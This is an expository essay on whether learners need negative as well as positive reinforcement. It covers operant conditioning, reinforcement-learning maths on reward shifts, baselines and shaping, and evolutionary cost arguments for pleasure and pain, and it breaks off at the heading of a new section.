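# Whether learning systems need negative as well as positive reinforcement signals

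## What counts as a negative signal

Animals, people and some computer programs learn from the consequences of what they do. They tend to repeat behaviour that leads to something good and do less of what leads to something bad. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning since the end of the nineteenth century, and computer scientists later built a branch of machine learning, reinforcement learning, on the same idea. Everyday life provides both kinds of consequence, as when a child gets cake in the kitchen but also gets burned by the stove. It is less obvious whether a learner needs both, or whether a dog, a pupil or a program could learn everything from praise alone.

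Put that way, the question has no single answer, because "praise alone" can exclude quite different things. At least five questions hide in it. Could the learner manage:

- if no punishing event ever followed what it did?
- if every reward it received were a number of zero or more?
- if no result ever turned out worse than it had expected?
- if training only ever made its actions more likely, and never less?
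- if it never entered an aversive state, such as pain or fear, that it works to end and that may feel bad?

A dog trainer who has stopped using a choke chain is thinking of punishing events, a programmer setting the rewards for a game-playing program is thinking of rewards below zero, and someone who worries about suffering cares mostly about aversive states. One can consistently believe that learning systems need some of these and not others, and a good argument about one may not apply to the rest.

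### Reinforcement and punishment in psychology

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner introduced the term operant conditioning for learning in which consequences depend on behaviour. He and his followers sorted consequences along two lines. "Positive" means that something arrived after the behaviour, and "negative" that something went away. "Reinforcement" means that the behaviour then became more frequent, and "punishment" that it became less frequent. Examples from Wichita State University's *Positive and negative reinforcement*, the University of Central Florida's *operant conditioning* and Lumen Learning's *Operant Conditioning* fill the four cells of the resulting grid:

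| | Behaviour becomes more frequent | Behaviour becomes less frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Something arrives | Positive reinforcement: a teacher praises a pupil in front of the class for a good test result | Positive punishment: a teacher scolds a student for texting in class |
| Something goes away | Negative reinforcement: a car stops beeping once the driver fastens the seat belt | Negative punishment: a parent takes away a toy after a child misbehaves |

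People regularly mistake negative reinforcement for punishment. eCampusOntario's *Operant conditioning contingencies* suggests a reason: in everyday speech "negative" means "bad". In operant conditioning it means only that something is taken away. If a car stops beeping when the driver buckles up, and the driver buckles up more readily next time, the behaviour has been negatively reinforced. Taking a tablet for a headache works the same way. The Association for Behavior Analysis International's *Suggestions for Teaching the Reinforcement Contingencies* counts avoidance as negative reinforcement alongside escape, so buckling up before the first beep is also an example.

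"Praise alone" is hard to define in terms of the grid. Negative reinforcement strengthens behaviour, as praise does, but it works by removing something unpleasant, so a rider must pull the rein before there is any pressure to release. Negative punishment weakens behaviour but needs no unpleasant stimulus, because the parent only takes away a toy. A trainer's promise to use "only rewards" clearly rules out scolding, but it is much less clear whether it rules out taking away toys.

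Psychologists also define punishment by its effect. If the student goes on texting as much as before, the scolding was not a punishment, whatever the teacher intended, and if a bored student enjoys the attention and texts more, it was reinforcement. (Recent machine-learning papers add a confusion of their own when they write "negative reinforcement" for penalising a language model's wrong outputs, which in Skinner's scheme sits closer to punishment.)

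### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's best-known textbook, describes a learner that meets a series of situations. The state is the information the learner has about its situation. In each state it takes an action, and after each action it receives a reward, a single number that may be positive, zero or negative. Its sole objective is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. Sutton and Barto say that in an animal, reward would correspond to a signal inside the brain, not to an object or event in the world. Food might trigger that signal, but so might a memory or a hallucination. They loosely compare high reward to pleasure and low reward to pain, but the comparison doesn't specify where zero falls.

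The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes two steps late adds 8.1 to the return. The value of a state, V(s), is the return the learner expects from that state onwards. The policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities.

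Sutton and Barto illustrate these terms with a program that learns noughts and crosses. The state is the arrangement of marks on the board, and an action puts a new mark in an empty square. A win counts 1 and a loss or a draw counts 0, so the value of a position is the program's estimate of its chance of winning from there. The program starts by rating every unfinished position 0.5. Its policy is to make the move that leads to the highest-rated position, apart from an occasional random move that lets it learn about positions it would otherwise never reach.

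The ratings improve through prediction errors. After each step the learner compares what it got, plus what it now expects, with what it expected before:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In this formula r is the reward just received, s is the old state and s′ the new one. δ is positive when things go better than the learner expected and negative when they go worse. The learner then moves its old estimate a fraction of the way towards the new evidence, V(s) ← V(s) + αδ, where α is a small step size. Suppose the program has rated a position 0.5 and its opponent wins on the next move. With no discounting, δ is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and with a step size of 0.1 the rating drops to 0.45. The error is negative although no score in the game is below zero. The error can also be negative before the game ends, as when a move from a position rated 0.5 to one rated 0.3 gives an error of −0.2.

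Prediction errors correct expectations. A policy-gradient method corrects behaviour, by adjusting the numbers θ that determine the policy (in a neural network, its weights). In its plain form the update is:

Δθ = α · A · ∇ log π(a|s)

The term π(a|s) is the probability of the action the learner took, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of change in θ that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. A learner seldom tries an unlikely action, so the logarithm compensates by making each trial of one move θ further. A is the advantage, the return minus a baseline, which is usually the return the learner expects. If the advantage is positive, the update makes the action more likely in proportion to it, and if the advantage is negative, the same formula makes the action less likely. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives this rule under the name REINFORCE with baseline.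 According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many methods for training language models build on this rule, and the baseline steadies learning without changing the average update.

In the actor–critic method, a common variant, δ replaces A, so the same number corrects both the expectation and the behaviour. Sutton and Barto call any number that multiplies the update a reinforcement signal. They distinguish it from the reward, and they warn that a reinforcement signal below zero is not what Skinner meant by negative reinforcement.

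### How the five senses come apart

A worker expects a bonus of 10 and gets 6. No further rewards or punishments are expected, so V(s′) is zero. The reward is positive, but the prediction error is 6 − 10 = −4. If an animal expects a shock with a value of −5 and gets one with a value of −2, again with nothing expected to follow, the reward is negative but the error is −2 − (−5) = +3.

The difference affects behaviour. Suppose a program chooses between two actions, each with a probability of 50%, and has a step size of 0.1 and a baseline equal to its expected reward. Under the simplest policy-gradient rule in Sutton and Barto's book, an action that earns a bonus of 6 against a baseline of 10 falls from 50% to about 40%. An action that brings a shock of −2 against a baseline of −5 rises to about 57%, which is sensible because the shock is milder than expected. Skinner's definitions depend only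 on whether the behaviour becomes more or less frequent, so by those definitions the bonus was the punishment and the shock was the reinforcer. Few people would use the words that way, which is a good reason to distinguish the event, the number and the effect on behaviour.

A prediction error can be negative even when nothing happens. If the worker expects a bonus of 10 and none comes, the reward is zero and the error is −10. A quantity that is never negative can also transmit a negative error. A neuron cannot fire at a rate below zero, so when Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski proposed in 1996 that certain brain cells transmit the prediction error δ, they added the cell's background firing rate to it. As Sutton and Barto explain the model, a negative error appears as a firing rate below that background level.

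A negative error and an update against an action usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. If a dog has always been fed after a bell, and one evening the bell rings but no dinner comes, the dog will expect dinner less strongly the next time it hears the bell. The dog did nothing to bring on the bell or the dinner, so there is no action for the error to make less likely. An update against an action can also occur without a negative error. If the two-action program receives a reward of 12 against a baseline of 10, the probability of the action it took rises from 50% to about 55%. The probability of the other action falls to about 45%, because the two must add up to 100%, even though the outcome was better than the baseline. Praising one action can therefore have part of the effect of punishing another, which matters for anyone who hopes to train by praise alone.

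An aversive state can occur without a negative prediction error. An animal that expects a shock with a value of −5 and receives it has a prediction error of zero and nothing new to learn, but the shock presumably still hurts. Seymour, in *Pain*, separates the sensing of a harmful stimulus from pain, which in his model is the internal signal that drives learning. He then asks whether that signal is the pain a person consciously feels or a separate, subconscious one, which calling it "pain" does not settle.

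Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, merges two senses of "negative signal", a negative evaluation and an unpleasant feeling. Learning needs a signed evaluation, better or worse, and Berg argues that this sign is the same property as valence, the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience. Berg identifies both with prediction error relative to a goal, but also grants that an agent that expects a large penalty and receives it is in a negative state despite having hardly any prediction error. It is doubtful that the phrase "relative to a goal" can account for this case. Berg's measure of evaluation in reinforcement learning is δ, which compares an outcome with an expectation, so δ cannot be what is bad about a fully expected shock. Feeling might still be identical to some other quantity in the learner, but then the need for signed errors in learning would not by itself show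 that learning needs feeling.

### Which arguments concern which sense

Evolutionary arguments mainly concern aversive states. They start from punishing events, such as injury, poison and predators, and are meant to explain why animals that face them have pain and fear as well as pleasure. Some are also meant to explain why a nervous system would handle harm and benefit separately. Sutton and Barto concede that a single number, positive for good and negative for bad, fits poorly with the different brain mechanisms behind approach and avoidance.

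Computational arguments concern the three senses of "negative signal" that a programmer can identify in a learning algorithm: rewards below zero, negative prediction errors, and updates that make an action less likely. The question of whether adding a constant to every reward changes what a program learns concerns only the first sense, while the question of what a language model gains from training on its own wrong answers concerns the third. Neither question depends on whether the program feels anything, unless someone adds a premise like Berg's.

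Psychological arguments about workers and pupils concern punishing events, such as a reprimand or a bad mark, and the aversive state of dreading one. They are easy to mistake for arguments about prediction error, because a pupil who gives a wrong answer in class is usually corrected and embarrassed at the same time.

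## Whether the sign of a reward matters to a learning algorithm

Suppose a program learning to balance a pole on a moving cart gets −1 each time the pole falls and 0 at every other step. After a fall, someone stands the pole up again and the run continues. A programmer could add 1 to every reward, so that a fall earns 0 and every other step earns 1. The program would then never receive a negative reward, but the best way to balance the pole would be the same. That is the main reason for thinking that the sign of a reward is only a convention.

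### Adding a constant to every reward

Call the added constant c. If a task never ends and the learner discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, the new return is

G′ = (r₁ + c) + γ(r₂ + c) + γ²(r₃ + c) + …

G′ = G + c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = G + c/(1 − γ)

Adding a constant c to every reward raises the return G by cH in an undiscounted task that always lasts H steps, and by c/(1 − γ) in a discounted task that never ends. In both cases the increase is the same for every policy. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, every return rises by 10, so a policy that was better by 3 is still better by 3. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also preserves the ranking of policies, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two days was warmer.

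Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, applies this result to pleasure and pain. He starts with a learner that has a fixed lifespan and never gets a reward above zero. He then adds a constant large enough to make every reward positive, and finds that the best sequence of actions stays the same. It seems absurd to him that the difference between happiness and suffering should depend on whether an algorithm's numbers have minus signs, especially since a computer stores negative numbers as strings of 0s and 1s, like any others. He allows a rare exception, in which a robot prints out its latest reward and a roboticist smiles at positive numbers and frowns at negative ones. The shift then changes what the robot sees, and might change what it does.

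The derivation is correct, but it concerns only the best policy, not how a learner finds it. It also assumes that the learner cannot affect how many rewards it will collect.

### Tasks that can end early

Many tasks break that second assumption. A game ends when someone wins, and a maze task ends when the learner gets out. No rewards arrive after that, so the return is the same as if the learner received zero at every later step. A programmer who adds c to all the rewards will usually forget to add it to these zeros, because they appear nowhere in the code.

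Suppose a goal is two steps away, reaching it ends the task, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The learner can go straight there or wander forever.

| Reward for each step | Going straight to the goal | Wandering forever |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 − 0.9 = −1.9 | −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10 |
| +1 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 |

Adding 2 to each reward changes the best behavior from reaching the goal quickly, at −1 a step, to never reaching it, at +1 a step. The same addition would be harmless in an endless task. It would also be harmless here if the learner kept receiving the extra 2 at every step after reaching the goal. Those later rewards are worth 0.81 × 20 = 16.2 at the start, so going straight to the goal would earn 1.9 + 16.2 = 18.1, against 10 for wandering. Both figures are exactly 20 higher than in the first row of the table, which matches the formula c/(1 − γ).

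The same mistake would affect the noughts-and-crosses program, which earns 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. If the programmer adds 1 to the reward for every move and the program plays first, a win on its third move earns 3 + 1 = 4, which is less than the 5 it earns for a draw that fills the board. The program would earn the most by delaying its win for as long as possible.

Tomasik identified an exception for learners whose lifespan can vary. If all its rewards were negative, such a learner would seek to end its life as soon as it could, and if all were positive, it would try to live as long as it could. He adds in a footnote that this depends on the value the learner initially assigns to being dead. It can't correct that value by experience, because it learns nothing after death. Zero matters here only because programmers usually assign it to the end of a task. If they assigned −50 instead,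 a life at −1 a step would seem worth prolonging.

The mistake is easy to make in adversarial imitation learning, a family of methods that train a learner to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given state and action came from the expert, and the learner's reward rises with D. One common choice of reward is −log(1 − D) and another is log D. Because D lies between 0 and 1, the first is never negative and the second is never positive, a difference that is easy to miss because both rise with D.

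In the smallest example in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), an expert goes from a first state to a second and then to a goal. The learner can instead step back from the second state to the first before trying again. With the never-negative reward, the first step earns about 0.3, the step to the goal about 0.477 and the step back nearly nothing. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns about 0.77 and the route with one detour returns about 1.06, so the learner can earn more than the expert by imitating it less accurately. The never-positive reward has the opposite bias because every additional step lowers the return, so the learner gains by ending the episode early.

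A reward that can take either sign does not necessarily solve the problem. Kostrikov and colleagues consider a third formula, log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. Early in training, the discriminator easily tells a clumsy learner from an expert, so D is low and most rewards are negative. Learners then often end episodes early to avoid further penalties.

They also ran a test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns more reward the longer it stays up. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state and action, so that it contained no information about the expert, and used the never-negative reward. The robot therefore received the same positive reward for each step it stayed in the episode, and nothing else. It still reached about a third of the expert's performance and did better than behavioural cloning, a method that copies the expert's recorded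 actions directly. On simulated robot-arm tasks where speed mattered, the same reward formula failed completely, despite 600 demonstrations. Anyone who had tried only Hopper might have credited the imitation method with performance that came from the reward being positive.

To fix this, they treated the end of an episode as a state like any other and learned a reward for it from the demonstrations, instead of leaving it at zero by default. The learned reward can then reflect whether the expert was trying to reach the end or delay it.

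### Starting estimates and exploration

Even in a task of fixed length, adding a constant to every reward can affect how a learner reaches the best policy, and sometimes whether it does. Value-based learners estimate what each action is worth and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. In a neural network, these estimates usually start near zero.

Suppose a learner always presses whichever of two buttons has the higher estimated reward. Button A gives a reward of 1, button B gives 2, and neither press affects later rewards. Both estimates start at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the learner happens to press A first. The estimate for A rises to 0.1, so the learner presses A again, and will do so forever. If 3 is subtracted from both rewards, A gives −2 and B gives −1. The first press then lowers the estimate for A to −0.2, so the learner tries B, which is still at 0. It switches between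 the two until its estimate for A falls below −1, and from then on it always presses B. B's reward is 1 higher than A's in both cases, but in the second case every reward is lower than the learner's estimate, which is why it tries the alternative.

An occasional random press would also have solved the first learner's problem. With all-positive rewards, the learner can still learn here, but it has to rely on some other source of exploration.

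In *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) generalised the point to neural networks. Adding a constant b to every reward shifts the true values by b/(1 − γ) but doesn't change the network's starting estimates. This is equivalent to keeping the old rewards and starting the estimates b/(1 − γ) lower. A negative b therefore makes a learner optimistic about whatever it hasn't tried, and a positive b makes it pessimistic. In a maze with a single reward of +1 at the far corner, subtracting a constant helped a simple learner find the goal sooner, and worked better than a standard method that adds a bonus for reaching rarely visited places.

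Random Network Distillation encourages exploration by adding a reward for unfamiliar states, and this bonus is always positive. When Sun and colleagues combined it with a value-based learner on five exploration tasks, the learner did worse than with no bonus. Every state is unfamiliar at the start of training, so the bonus raises all rewards at once. This makes what the learner has already done look better than what it hasn't, so it explores less. The technique helped after the researchers subtracted a constant, so that the most unfamiliar state earned roughly zero and familiar ones earned less.

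These experiments don't fully isolate the effect of starting estimates, because several of the tasks end when the learner reaches a goal. In those tasks, subtracting from the reward at each step also increases the penalty for delay. But a learner that has never reached the goal has never experienced the task ending, so the implicit reward of zero after the end can't explain much of its early exploration.

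Pessimism sometimes helps a program that learns from a fixed log of past behaviour, because the program can't test its guesses and can easily overrate an action that the log never shows. In Sun and colleagues' experiments with such logs, adding a positive constant to every reward improved performance and adding a negative one harmed it. They concede that there is no theory yet for how large the constant should be. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) also shifts rewards by a constant, to encourage exploration in a program that learns to adjust the settings of a genetic algorithm.

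### Baselines and the direction of an update

The sign that matters to a policy-gradient learner is the sign of the advantage, the number that multiplies each update. Suppose action A earns 11 and action B earns 9. With no baseline, the learner makes whichever action it tries more likely. With a baseline of 10, the multipliers are +1 for A and −1 for B, so trying A makes A more likely and trying B makes B less likely.

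It may look as though the first learner is simply doing it wrong. But it does get the right answer on average. Let a single number θ set the preference for A, and let both actions start at 50%. The term ∇ log π is then +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and before multiplication by the step size the updates are:

| | Update after trying A | Update after trying B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 11 × 0.5 = +5.5 | 9 × (−0.5) = −4.5 | +0.5 |
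| Baseline of 10 | 1 × 0.5 = +0.5 | (−1) × (−0.5) = +0.5 | +0.5 |

Without a baseline, the learner takes a large step towards A if it tries A and a nearly equal step back if it tries the other action. It makes progress only because a reward of 11 produces a larger step than a reward of 9. With the baseline, it takes a small step towards A whichever action it tries. The average step is the same in both cases, as it is for any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled action. The action probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of ∇ log π over all actions is zero, and multiplying it by a constant baseline still gives zero.

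*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) found that a lack of negative updates can do more than add noise. It can leave even a patient learner stuck on the worse action. The experiment used two levers, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and a baseline of −1. Subtracting the baseline gave update multipliers of 2 and 1, so the learner made every action it tried more likely. It learned by natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the sampled action. In 100 runs of 200 steps, the learner got stuck on the worse lever 5%, 14% or 22% of the time, with higher rates at larger step sizes.

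A learner gets stuck through a run of bad luck in which each pull of the worse lever makes another more likely. If that lever's probability approaches 1 quickly enough, there is a real chance that the learner will never try the other one again. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. The average update still points towards the better lever, but that average depends on large corrections that the learner receives only when it pulls the better lever.

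To rule out noise as the explanation, they compared baselines that produce equally noisy updates. Three levers gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the baselines were set at equal distances above and below the least noisy one. With the lower baseline, some runs settled on the 0.7 lever. With the higher one, all 15 runs ended on the best lever, though more slowly. Even the least noisy baseline sometimes failed, because it could fall below 0.7, and then each pull of the second-best lever made the learner more likely to pull it again. They argue that a good baseline gives good actions a positive multiplier and the others a negative one, so the learner here has to treat 0.7 as a bad result even though the reward is positive.

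A similar pattern appeared in a small world of four rooms, where nearby goals gave rewards of 0.3 and 0.6 and the furthest gave 1. Learners with low baselines settled early on poor policies, and the learner with the lowest baseline failed to reach any goal in the time allowed. Learners with higher baselines earned more reward, though they did not fully settle on the best route either. These results are experimental, since the proofs cover only the levers.

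*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) later explained why the usual baseline, the reward the learner currently expects, works so well. As one action comes to dominate, the expected reward approaches that action's own reward, so the difference between them shrinks and the updates get smaller. Without a baseline, repeatedly sampling one action makes the probability of all the others shrink exponentially. The baseline keeps that probability from shrinking faster than 1/t, where t is the number of steps, which is just slow enough to guarantee that the learner will try the alternatives again. Once it finds a better action, the baseline rises above the dominant action's reward, and the dominant action starts to become less likely.

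The guarantee does not limit how long the learner can take to find the best action. In one simulation, the best of 20 actions gave an average reward of 0.97 and the second best gave 0.95. The rewards were very noisy, and the learner started with an 88% probability of choosing the second-best action. It took about 8 million steps to shift to the best one.

These results don't prove that learning requires updates against an action. Chung and colleagues also show that the learner will find the best lever with any bounded baseline, even one that makes every multiplier positive, provided that a separate rule keeps it trying every lever often enough and the updates correct for that rule. The learner must keep sampling the alternatives. A baseline ensures this by reinforcing the current favourite less, and some methods for training language models calculate their baseline by averaging the scores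 of several answers to the same question.

### Paying for progress and ignoring setbacks

Adding a constant raises all rewards by the same amount, but people who want to train with praise alone often intend to reward good behaviour and give zero reward for bad. This scheme changes the differences between rewards as well as their signs, and it causes problems even in tasks of fixed length.

Lenhart Schubert, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, illustrated the difficulty with a robot that may hurt its leg, in a passage Tomasik quotes in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. If the designer made careful treatment of an injured leg pleasurable, the robot would probably try to get injured so that it could enjoy the treatment. If the designer instead rewarded the robot whenever it noticed that it had avoided an injury, it would look for danger, because without danger there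 would be nothing to avoid. Schubert worries that a third version, which gets happier the safer it feels, might neglect an accidental injury. He thinks the problem "may be solvable, but it doesn't look easy".

For a reinforcement learner it is easier than he suggests, as long as the reward depends on the condition of the leg and not only on the robot's sense of safety. Let each step with a healthy leg earn 2 and each step of limping around on an untreated leg earn 1. Lying still for repairs earns 0 and takes five steps. With γ = 0.9 and an endless life, the three courses are worth:

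- 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 for staying healthy;
- 0.9⁵ × 20 ≈ 11.8 for an injured robot that gets its leg repaired and stays healthy afterwards;
- 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 for an injured robot that limps on.

The robot avoids injury and goes for repairs after an accident, even though no reward is below zero and the repairs themselves earn less than anything else it could do. The first two designs failed because they tied the reward to an episode of injury or danger, so the robot earned more over its lifetime with such episodes than without them.

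Schubert's last version shifts the whole scale upwards, so that the robot's feelings are all more or less positive. He points out that if the shift doesn't change its behaviour, the injured robot will still yell for help as if it were suffering. The upward shift works as a way of controlling behaviour, but we can't tell whether the robot would in fact suffer by calculating returns.

The flaw in Schubert's first two designs appeared in a real experiment with a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a program to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a distant goal. A program rewarded only on arrival may never arrive, so they added rewards along the way, a practice known as shaping. At first they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal and didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in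 circles, because it was rewarded for the part of each circle that approached the goal and wasn't penalised for the rest.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known "bugs" of this kind to the form of the additional rewards and described a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. For a move from s to s′ the learner then receives a bonus of

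F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the bonus is simply the gain in potential. A climber who earns a pound for every metre gained and pays one back for every metre lost can't make money by walking round a hill, because he finishes at the height at which he started. In the same way the undiscounted bonuses sum to zero round any loop, whatever its shape.

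With discounting, the bonuses in an endless task add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state and the potentials are bounded. Nothing the learner does afterwards affects that total, so the best policy stays the same. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also establishes a converse: unless the designer knows something more about the task, any other kind of bonus risks making a worse policy look best. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number remains safe.)

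The constant from the beginning fits this scheme too. If every state has the potential −c/(1 − γ), then F equals c at every step. If the task can end, the end state must have a potential of zero, so the bonus for the final step becomes c/(1 − γ). In the example of the goal two steps away, c was 2 and γ was 0.9, so the final bonus would be 20. Going straight to the goal would then earn (−1 + 2) + 0.9 × (−1 + 20) = 18.1, the same figure as before. A constant shift goes wrong in tasks that can end early because the programmer leaves out this final bonus.

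An example with a cart instead of the bicycle shows what was wrong with rewarding progress alone. The cart starts on a straight track, two steps from its goal, and every run lasts ten steps whether or not the cart reaches the goal. The table shows the total additional reward the cart collects under different reward values for a step towards the goal, a step spent standing still and a step away.

| Approach, standing still, retreat | Goes to the goal and waits there | Shuttles forwards and back | Never moves |
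|---|---|---|---|
| +1, 0, −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The second scheme gives 1 more per step than the first, which adds 10 to every total over ten steps. Under both, going to the goal earns 2 more than shuttling. A trainer who refuses to use negative numbers can therefore use the second scheme and lose nothing, but only because the length of the run is fixed. If the run ended on arrival, going straight to the goal would earn 4 under the second scheme, while standing still for ten steps would earn 10. The third scheme also has no negative numbers, and it is the one the cart can exploit, because shuttling earns 5 and going to the goal, as the trainer wanted, earns 2.

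A step back must therefore earn a smaller reward than standing still, and the size of the gap matters. With rewards of 3 for a step forward, 1 for standing still and 0 for a step back, shuttling back and forth earns 15 over ten steps, while going to the goal earns 14. To remove the incentive to shuttle, a step back must lose at least as much, relative to standing still, as a step forward gains.

But the reward for moving away from the goal doesn't have to be negative. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the cart is 20 steps away and γ is 0.9, the formula F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) gives a bonus of 2.9 for a step forward, 2.0 for standing still and 1.1 for a step back. If the baseline is the bonus for standing still, and only the immediate bonus counts, the step back has an advantage of 1.1 − 2.0 = −0.9, so the update makes it less likely.

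## Why evolution might produce both pleasure and pain

An animal could feel mildly content when it touches a flame and delighted when it eats. If its life has a fixed length, it should still avoid flames and look for food, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour earns the most. The British philosopher David Pearce has suggested that future minds might live like this, steered by "gradients of bliss", meaning differences between more and less pleasant states. Gradients of agony ought to work just as well, yet real animals seem to have feelings on both sides of a neutral point.

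An explanation has to appeal to something that the arithmetic of rewards leaves out. The most developed one appeals to cost.

### The cost of a feeling

In *Towards Welfare Biology*, the welfare economist Ng (1995) asked why starving animals suffer instead of just enjoying themselves less. Ng's answer rests on three premises: enjoyment and suffering both use up energy and tissue, each additional unit of either uses up more than the last, and suffering is unlikely to use up much less than enjoyment.

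Suppose success has to feel 10 units better than failure before an animal will try hard enough, and that producing a feeling takes resources equal to the square of its strength. If success brings a pleasure of 10 and failure brings nothing, one success and one failure take 100 + 0 = 100 units of resources. If success brings a pleasure of 5 and failure a suffering of 5, they take 25 + 25 = 50, which is half as much for the same incentive.

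Even if a feeling used resources only in proportion to its strength, an animal that could suffer would use fewer, because most moments are neither successes nor failures. With just one success and one failure, both arrangements would use 10 units. But suppose there are also 98 ordinary moments, which rank 5 above failure and 5 below success. An animal that feels nothing at failure must then feel a pleasure of 5 at every ordinary moment and 10 at success, which uses 500 units in total. An animal that feels nothing at ordinary moments uses only 10, because it feels a pleasure of 5 at success and a pain of 5 at failure. Ng thinks this is why we feel neutral most of the time.

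In 2016 the programmer Buck Shlegeris worked out where to put the zero point between reward and punishment to minimize their cost. In his example, a robot collects trash and brings home 10, 11 or 13 pieces, three outcomes we can treat as equally likely. Its owner rewards it with chocolates or punishes it with pieces of coal, each of which costs a dollar. The robot dislikes a piece of coal exactly as much as it likes a chocolate. To keep the robot's incentives the same, each additional piece of trash must always earn it one more chocolate or one fewer piece of coal, but the owner can choose the zero point, the amount of trash that earns neither.

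| Zero at | Rewards for 10, 11 and 13 pieces | Total cost, if proportional | Total cost, if squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 11, 13 | 34 | 390 |
| 10 | 0, 1, 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 11 (the median) | −1, 0, 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 11⅓ (the mean) | −1⅓, −⅓, 1⅔ | 3⅓ | 4⅔ |

If the cost of a reward is proportional to its size, whether positive or negative, the cheapest place to set the zero is the median result. Raising the zero slightly saves money on every result above it and loses the same amount on every result below it, so the owner should keep raising it until there are as many results below it as above. If the cost grows with the square of the reward, large rewards are disproportionately expensive and the cheapest zero is the mean. The average reward is then zero, so the positive and negative rewards of a creature built on this principle would cancel out over its life, however well it did.

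Shlegeris also considered costs that grow as some other power, p, of the reward. He said that if the results are skewed to the right, with a few unusually good ones, the average reward is positive for p between 1 and 2 and negative for p above 2. The trash robot example fits this claim. At p = 1.5, the zero point with the lowest cost is about 11.1 and the average reward is +0.23. At p = 3, they are about 11.5 and −0.13.

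Shlegeris's rule does not always hold. Take five equally likely hauls of 7, 7, 11, 11 and 14 pieces. The mean is 10 and the median is 11, so at p = 1 the average reward is −1. Under the rule, the average should be positive for every p above 2. It is positive just above 2, but at p = 4 the optimal zero is about 10.1, so the average is negative again. The rule fails here because "skewed" can mean either that the mean and median differ or that the largest deviations lie on one side, and for these hauls the two definitions give opposite directions of skew. The rule holds exactly when there are only two possible results.

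The cheapest scheme depends on the prices of coal and chocolate as well as their powers. If a piece of coal cost $3 and a chocolate still cost $1, a zero at 11 would cost 3 + 0 + 2 = 5, and a zero at 10 would cost 4. The cheapest scheme would then contain no punishment. Ng's premise that suffering is not much less costly than enjoyment does not rule out this case. To explain suffering, he needs to assume that it is not much more costly than enjoyment, and in an appendix he acknowledges that the result might fail if enjoyment were "very much less costly".

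### How much suffering the cost argument predicts

Ng drew a bleaker conclusion from the same premises. Most species produce far more young than can survive. A bullfrog lays between 6,000 and 20,000 eggs in a brood, and in a stable population only about one daughter per mother survives to breed. Ng argued that if failures outnumber successes, total suffering must exceed total enjoyment, a claim he called the Buddhist Premise.

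Ng recognised that something pushes the other way. When failures are common, it is expensive to make each one very unpleasant, so the cheapest arrangement makes each failure hurt less and success feel better. He judged by means of a diagram that the number of failures would outweigh this effect. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, showed that the diagram had misled him. Take four failures for every success, and again let success feel 10 units better than failure. The cheapest arrangements are:

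| Power p at which cost grows | Enjoyment of the one success | Suffering of each failure | Suffering of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 13.3 |

Enjoyment exceeds suffering in the top row, equals it in the middle row and falls short of it in the bottom row. The dividing line is p = 2, as in Shlegeris's rule for two results. Groff and Ng found no established research on the resources needed to produce feelings. They looked for hints in related fields, such as the finding that people need a bigger difference to tell two long lines apart than two short ones. They concluded that evolutionary theory alone gives little reason to expect more suffering than enjoyment, or the reverse.

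Their correction doesn't change the original answer to the puzzle, since every row of the table includes some suffering. But that answer depends on how much energy a feeling takes, which nobody has measured either. Ng supports the premise that feelings take energy by pointing out that we usually feel neutral, which is what he wants the premise to explain. The feeling itself may also take little energy compared with what accompanies it, such as a racing heart and a sprint for cover. In that case the neutral point would be wherever the body has nothing urgent to do, and the energy used for signalling would hardly matter.

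The most efficient zero depends on what usually happens, which can change. If the trash robot moves to a tidier street, where it finds 4, 5 or 7 pieces, keeping the zero at 11 takes 17 units of signal in total, while moving it to 5 takes 3. An efficient system of feelings should therefore adapt to its circumstances, and people do get used to comfort and to some kinds of hardship. But a robot whose zero has fully adapted gets the same average reward in both streets, so its rewards give it no reason to return to the one with more trash. An animal that minimized the signalling behind its feelings would similarly lose information it needs.

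### Making one thing painful

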